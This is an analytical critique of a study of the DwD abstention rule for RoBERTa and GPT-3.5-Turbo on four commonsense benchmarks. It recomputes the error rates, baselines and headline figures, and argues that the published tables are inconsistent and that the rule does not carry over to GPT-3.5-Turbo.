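The questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday reasoning, each with one correct option per question:

- aNLI gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses better explains them.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a passage and four possible continuations.
- PIQA names a practical goal, such as making a funnel, and two ways to reach it.
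- SocialIQA describes a social situation and asks a question about it, with three options.

Shen and Kejriwal fine-tuned RoBERTa on each benchmark in turn. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo without fine-tuning and prompted it for a confidence score on every option. Because every option has a score, we can tell which answer the model would have given even when the rule makes it abstain.

The original experiments compared the proposed rule with three baselines. The random rule flips a coin to decide whether to abstain. The confidence-spread rule abstains if the standard deviation of the model's scores across the options is low, which happens when the model gives every option about the same score. The calibrator is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses the length of the prompt, the length of the selected answer and the model's confidence in each option.

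Their own rule is called DwD, for "Deciding when to Decide", and is also a random forest. It uses five kinds of feature:

- the length of the prompt;
- the length of the selected answer;
- the spread of the model's confidence scores;
- the similarity in meaning between the prompt and each option, as measured by a separate small language model;
- the spread of those similarities.

DwD is trained on equal numbers of original questions and questions altered so that no option is right, without labels showing which questions RoBERTa got wrong. It relies on the questions RoBERTa would get wrong looking enough like altered ones for the forest to catch them. The confidence-spread rule and the calibrator were trained on the same kind of data, so none of the rules was trained to detect errors. A scorer trained on graded answers, like the one Terven and colleagues built, would have been a stronger baseline.

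DwD did fairly well at the task it was trained for. The version trained on wrong prompts distinguished altered questions from originals with 79% to 94% accuracy when the test used the same alteration as training, and 62% to 77% when it used the other two. Chance is 50%. The version trained on empty prompts scored at least 97% on empty prompts and about 50% on everything else. It had presumably learned to check whether there was a prompt, and Shen and Kejriwal left it out of the later tests.

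### Both rates for DwD

These are the two rates for DwD trained on wrong prompts, with Youden's J (the two rates added together, minus 1) calculated from them:

| Benchmark | RoBERTa: risk sensitivity | RoBERTa: risk specificity | RoBERTa: J | GPT-3.5-Turbo: risk sensitivity | GPT-3.5-Turbo: risk specificity | GPT-3.5-Turbo: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 0.928 | 0.580 | 0.51 | 0.912 | 0.120 | 0.03 |
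| HellaSwag | 0.959 | 0.684 | 0.64 | 0.954 | 0.054 | 0.01 |
| PIQA | 0.836 | 0.576 | 0.41 | 0.826 | 0.206 | 0.03 |
| SocialIQA | 0.781 | 0.531 | 0.31 | 0.758 | 0.231 | −0.01 |

On RoBERTa, DwD clearly separates right answers from wrong ones. On HellaSwag it lets through 96% of the right answers and stops 68% of the wrong ones, which is better than the running example on both rates. None of the baselines comes close:

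| Rule on RoBERTa | J: aNLI | J: HellaSwag | J: PIQA | J: SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Confidence spread, wrong prompts | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Confidence spread, right answer removed | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| Calibrator, wrong prompts | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Calibrator, right answer removed | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
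| DwD, wrong prompts | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| DwD, right answer removed | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The −0.33 on PIQA is strange. With only two options, a low spread means the scores are close to 50:50, so the rule amounts to a confidence threshold. The rule passed 49% of the right answers and 81% of the wrong ones, which would mean that RoBERTa was usually more confident when it was wrong. That is possible but unusual for a fine-tuned classifier, and an error in the baseline seems at least as likely.

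The comparison also lacks the simplest rival, a system that always answers. Its composite risk is the base error rate, which a reader can work out from the 2023 table. For each rule the table gives both rates and the relative risk ratio (RRR), and in the formula that connects them the base error rate is the only unknown. The random and DwD rows give slightly different answers for RoBERTa, so this table uses the midpoint:

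| Composite risk on RoBERTa | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 18% | 16% | 25% | 22% |
| DwD, wrong prompts | 14% | 8% | 23% | 27% |
| Best of the baselines | 26% | 28% | 46% | 40% |

Every baseline did more harm than good by Shen and Kejriwal's definition of a mistake. DwD helped on three benchmarks, only slightly on PIQA, and made SocialIQA worse. Per 1,000 SocialIQA questions, it prevented about 118 errors and withheld about 170 right answers. That is still worthwhile if an error is at least one and a half times as bad as a needless abstention, which it may well be.

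The 2024 paper quotes some questions where DwD goes wrong. One PIQA item asks whether to make a funnel from the top half or the bottom half of a plastic bottle. Both models answered correctly, and DwD withheld both answers. Another asks how to prepare a steak and offers two long instructions that differ in whether the meat comes out of warm or cold storage. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose wrongly, and DwD let the answer through. Options that differ by a single word score as nearly identical on a measure of similarity in meaning, so that feature can't help much here. The paper suggests that a rule trained on artificially ambiguous questions may learn to detect ambiguity more than answerability.

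### Moving the rule to GPT-3.5-Turbo

Shen and Kejriwal tested whether DwD would carry over to GPT-3.5-Turbo without retraining. They applied the forest trained on RoBERTa's confidence scores to GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores.

The researchers also tested whether a DwD rule trained on RoBERTa would work on GPT-3.5-Turbo. On PIQA, the RRR was 0.227 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the lowest of any system on that benchmark and lower than the 0.308 for RoBERTa under the same rule. On aNLI and HellaSwag, DwD let through more than 90% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's right answers. From these results, the 2023 paper claims "a reasonable degree of generalization", and the 2024 paper makes the stronger claim that "it generalizes well". The researchers had a practical reason to care about this. RoBERTa is free to download and cheap to fine-tune, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was closed and gave only rough confidence estimates. If the rule worked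 on both, a developer could build a safeguard for a commercial model without access to its internals.

The two rates support neither version. DwD let through most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's right answers because it let through most answers of any kind. On HellaSwag, it let through 95.4% of the right answers and 94.6% of the wrong ones. If both models had the running example's base error rate of 20%, the aNLI rates would bring selective risk down to 10% for RoBERTa but only to 19.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The version of DwD trained with the right answer removed was no better, with J values of 0.01, −0.10, 0.01 and −0.04 on the four benchmarks.

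The low RRR on PIQA doesn't support the claim, because a random rule's RRR depends only on how often the model is wrong. The published figures for that cell imply a base error rate of about 18%, and at that rate a coin flip's expected RRR is also 0.227.

There is a further problem with the ratios for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A base error rate belongs to the model and the questions, so it should come out the same whichever rule produced the figures. In the 2023 table it doesn't:

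| Base error rate implied by each row | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, random rule | 19% | 17% | 25% | 22% |
| RoBERTa, DwD trained on wrong prompts | 17% | 14% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, DwD trained on wrong prompts | 32% | 35% | 18% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, DwD trained with right answer removed | 20% | 16% | 25% | 21% |

The RoBERTa rows roughly agree. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo rows, the same model gets 35% of HellaSwag wrong in one and 16% in the other, a difference too large to come from rounding. Either the two rows come from different samples of questions or some of the published figures are wrong. The last row closely resembles RoBERTa's, so its ratios may have been calculated from RoBERTa's answers by mistake, but this can't be determined from the table. J uses only the two rates, so an error confined to the ratios would not change its near-zero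 values.

We can only guess why the rule failed to transfer. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote its confidence scores in reply to a prompt, and they may have been spread quite differently from the scores RoBERTa calculates. If so, the forest applied cut-offs learned from RoBERTa's scores to scores on a different scale. Retraining DwD on GPT-3.5-Turbo's own scores would test this.

### The random rule's relative risk ratios

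The 2023 paper reports an RRR for every rule, including the coin flip:

| RRR on RoBERTa | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.241 | 0.212 | 0.322 | 0.289 | 0.266 |
| DwD, wrong prompts | 0.237 | 0.182 | 0.308 | 0.257 | 0.246 |
| DwD, right answer removed | 0.247 | 0.193 | 0.342 | 0.279 | 0.265 |

According to a note under the table, all of the ratios are significant at the 95% level, including the coin flip's. According to the text, the ratios show that every rule, including the baselines, significantly reduces composite risk when it answers. The text describes DwD's mean of 0.246 as a risk about 25% as high when the rule answers as when it abstains. By the same reading, the coin flip's risk would be 27% as high when it answers as when it abstains.

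On aNLI and PIQA, the coin flip even beats the second version of DwD, although that version has a J of 0.38 on both. Shen and Kejriwal's chosen ratio understates DwD's performance here. On the conventional relative risk of an error, the random rule would score about 1 on HellaSwag, and DwD trained on wrong prompts would score about 0.08.

The 2024 paper still describes the random baseline in its methods but omits it from its tables for the two rates and the RRR, so a reader of that paper alone cannot tell how close 0.246 is to chance.

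### The HellaSwag sentence

Both papers also plot DwD's selective risk against coverage. In their one example, DwD leads RoBERTa to "abstain from 1.8% of incorrect instances" at 90% coverage on HellaSwag, and from 3.3% at 85% coverage.

The 3.3% figure is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that DwD withholds 3.3% of the wrong answers, a risk specificity of 0.033. Withholding 15% of answers at random would catch 15% of the errors, so DwD would be much worse than chance. If the 3.3% is instead a share of all questions, random abstention would catch errors on 2% to 3% of all questions, and DwD would be only a little better than chance.

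Neither reading fits the table, which is considerably more favourable to DwD than the sentence promoting it. The table gives DwD a risk sensitivity of 0.959 and a risk specificity of 0.684. If the base error rate is 17%, as the random row implies, coverage is about 85% and the withheld errors are 12% of all questions. If it is 14%, as DwD's own row implies, coverage is 87% and the withheld errors are about 9%.

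At 85% coverage, the correct answers that DwD withholds make up about 3.4% of all questions, close to the 3.3% in the example. "Incorrect" may be a slip for "correct", in which case the example counts the correct answers lost by abstaining, where the reader expects the wrong answers avoided.

### What the headline percentages refer to

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, DwD lets a model address "an extra 20.1% of low-risk inference tasks" and skip a further 19.8% of high-risk ones that it would have got wrong. The abstract doesn't give the baseline for the extra 20.1%, but it can't be the model without an abstention rule, because that model already answers everything.

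The abstract's figures probably come from the table of rates. Averaged over both versions and all four benchmarks, DwD on RoBERTa has a risk sensitivity of 0.822 and a risk specificity of 0.573. The same averages over the five baseline rows are 0.621 and 0.376. The differences, 20.1 and 19.7 percentage points, match the abstract's figures within rounding. If this is the source, DwD passed 20 more of every 100 right answers and stopped 20 more of every 100 wrong ones than the average of the baselines, which include a coin flip. Without the coin flip, the gains would be 17 and 23 points.

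The other headline margins seem to have similar origins. The 2023 paper reports that DwD reduces decision risk by 28.3% when the test questions have the same alteration as the training questions and by 18.9% when they don't. Both figures match DwD's lead over the average of all three baselines, one of which is a coin flip. The 28.3% figure also includes the version trained on empty prompts, which the paper elsewhere rejects as overfitted. Over the calibrator alone, that lead would be about 16 points.

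A fifth figure is harder to defend. The 2023 paper reports that DwD reduces GPT-3.5-Turbo's additional composite risk, measured by risk sensitivity, by 17.9% compared with the next best baseline. But the table has no baselines for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The number matches the difference in average risk sensitivity between GPT-3.5-Turbo with DwD (0.795) and *RoBERTa* with the calibrator (0.616), which is a comparison of two rules on two different models. The calibrator also isn't the next best rule on risk sensitivity, since the confidence-spread rule averages 0.688. Shen's *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, a two-page doctoral summary for a 2024 conference, describes the study as ongoing and repeats the 28.3%, 18.9% and 17.9% figures.

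*Does AI understand common sense?* (Lee, 2024), a news article from the University of Southern California, where both researchers worked, reports that the framework led models to answer an extra 20.1% of "low-risk" questions and to abstain from 19.8% of "high-risk" ones. The article drops the word "further" before the second figure, so a difference between rules reads as the whole share of errors withheld, which was 57% on RoBERTa. It also describes the high-risk cases as complex and ambiguous, but they are only the questions the model would have got wrong. The rates come from the original, unaltered questions, each of which has a right answer.

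### Five, ten and fifteen choices

The 2024 paper adds a study of "choice overload", named after the difficulty people have in deciding between too many options. The experiment drew 50 questions from each benchmark, kept the right answer to each and added wrong ones until there were 5, 10 or 15 choices. The wrong answers came either at random from unrelated questions or from the questions with the most similar prompts. The procedure ran three times for each number of choices, and a manual check confirmed that every question still had only one right answer.

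With five choices and random wrong answers, both models became more accurate on most benchmarks. The paper suggests that a few random options may help a model identify the right one. A simpler explanation is that the new questions drop the original wrong answers, which the benchmark's designers had picked to be tempting, and replace them with unrelated text. A PIQA question, for example, goes from two choices to five but loses its only hard wrong answer. Beyond five choices, accuracy fell as the number grew, most sharply at fifteen. When the wrong answers came from similar questions, even five choices lowered accuracy significantly in every case except GPT-3.5-Turbo on aNLI.

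The experiment tested eight versions of DwD, one for each combination of four training benchmarks and two alterations. Every question has a right answer, so the paper's ideal is a rule that always answers. The best versions answered over 80% of the questions for RoBERTa and 75% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they answered less often as the models' accuracy fell. That drop is a flaw by the paper's ideal, but under the two rates a rule scores better when it withholds an answer that would have been wrong.

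The versions trained on SocialIQA let through an average of 80.8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's right answers. The one trained on wrong prompts reached 91.8% on the other three benchmarks, but risk sensitivity dropped to about 0.6 on SocialIQA itself. Doing worst on the training benchmark is odd, and the paper attributes it to SocialIQA being harder. The highest risk specificity mentioned in the text is 0.68, for a version trained with the right answer removed and tested on aNLI and SocialIQA questions with random wrong answers.

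That last result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that errs on such a question has picked text from an unrelated item. This is very close to DwD's training data, where altered questions paired a prompt with options that didn't belong to it. The small samples also make the rates imprecise. If a model is 80% accurate, it makes 10 errors on a set of 50 questions, and each one moves risk specificity by 10 points. Choosing the best of eight rules after seeing the results adds some luck too. Still, the paper reports that RoBERTa with DwD had higher rates than GPT-3.5-Turbo with DwD here, as on the original benchmarks.

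### Later use of the two rates

The institute where Shen and Kejriwal did the work lists their 2023 paper as a preprint. Limited searches in October 2026 found no published revision and no later paper by anyone else that reports risk specificity and risk sensitivity under those names.

Later studies of abstention use other measures. Wang and colleagues report calibration error, the area under a curve of accuracy against abstention, and regret, which is how far a model's decisions fall short of the best policy for a given penalty. Vasisht and colleagues report "specificity", but in the ordinary medical sense.

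Terven and colleagues use coverage, selective risk and the score that builds the threshold t into its payoffs. At any one threshold, an identity ties the three together:

average score = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

For the running example this is 0.80 × (0.90 − t), which equals the 0.72 − 0.80t obtained earlier from the two rates and the base error rate. The identity uses only answers that the system gave, so a tester can compute the score without finding out what the model would have said when it abstained. This probably explains the preference for these measures more than any objection to the two rates does.

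Zhang and colleagues object to a group of measures used in earlier work on training models to abstain, including the hallucination rate. A system can lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random, without getting any better at choosing which answers to withhold. If the running example withheld a random tenth of the answers it now gives, its hallucination rate, as calculated earlier, would drop from 0.29 to 0.20. Its risk specificity would also appear to improve, rising from 0.60 to 0.64, but its risk sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.81.
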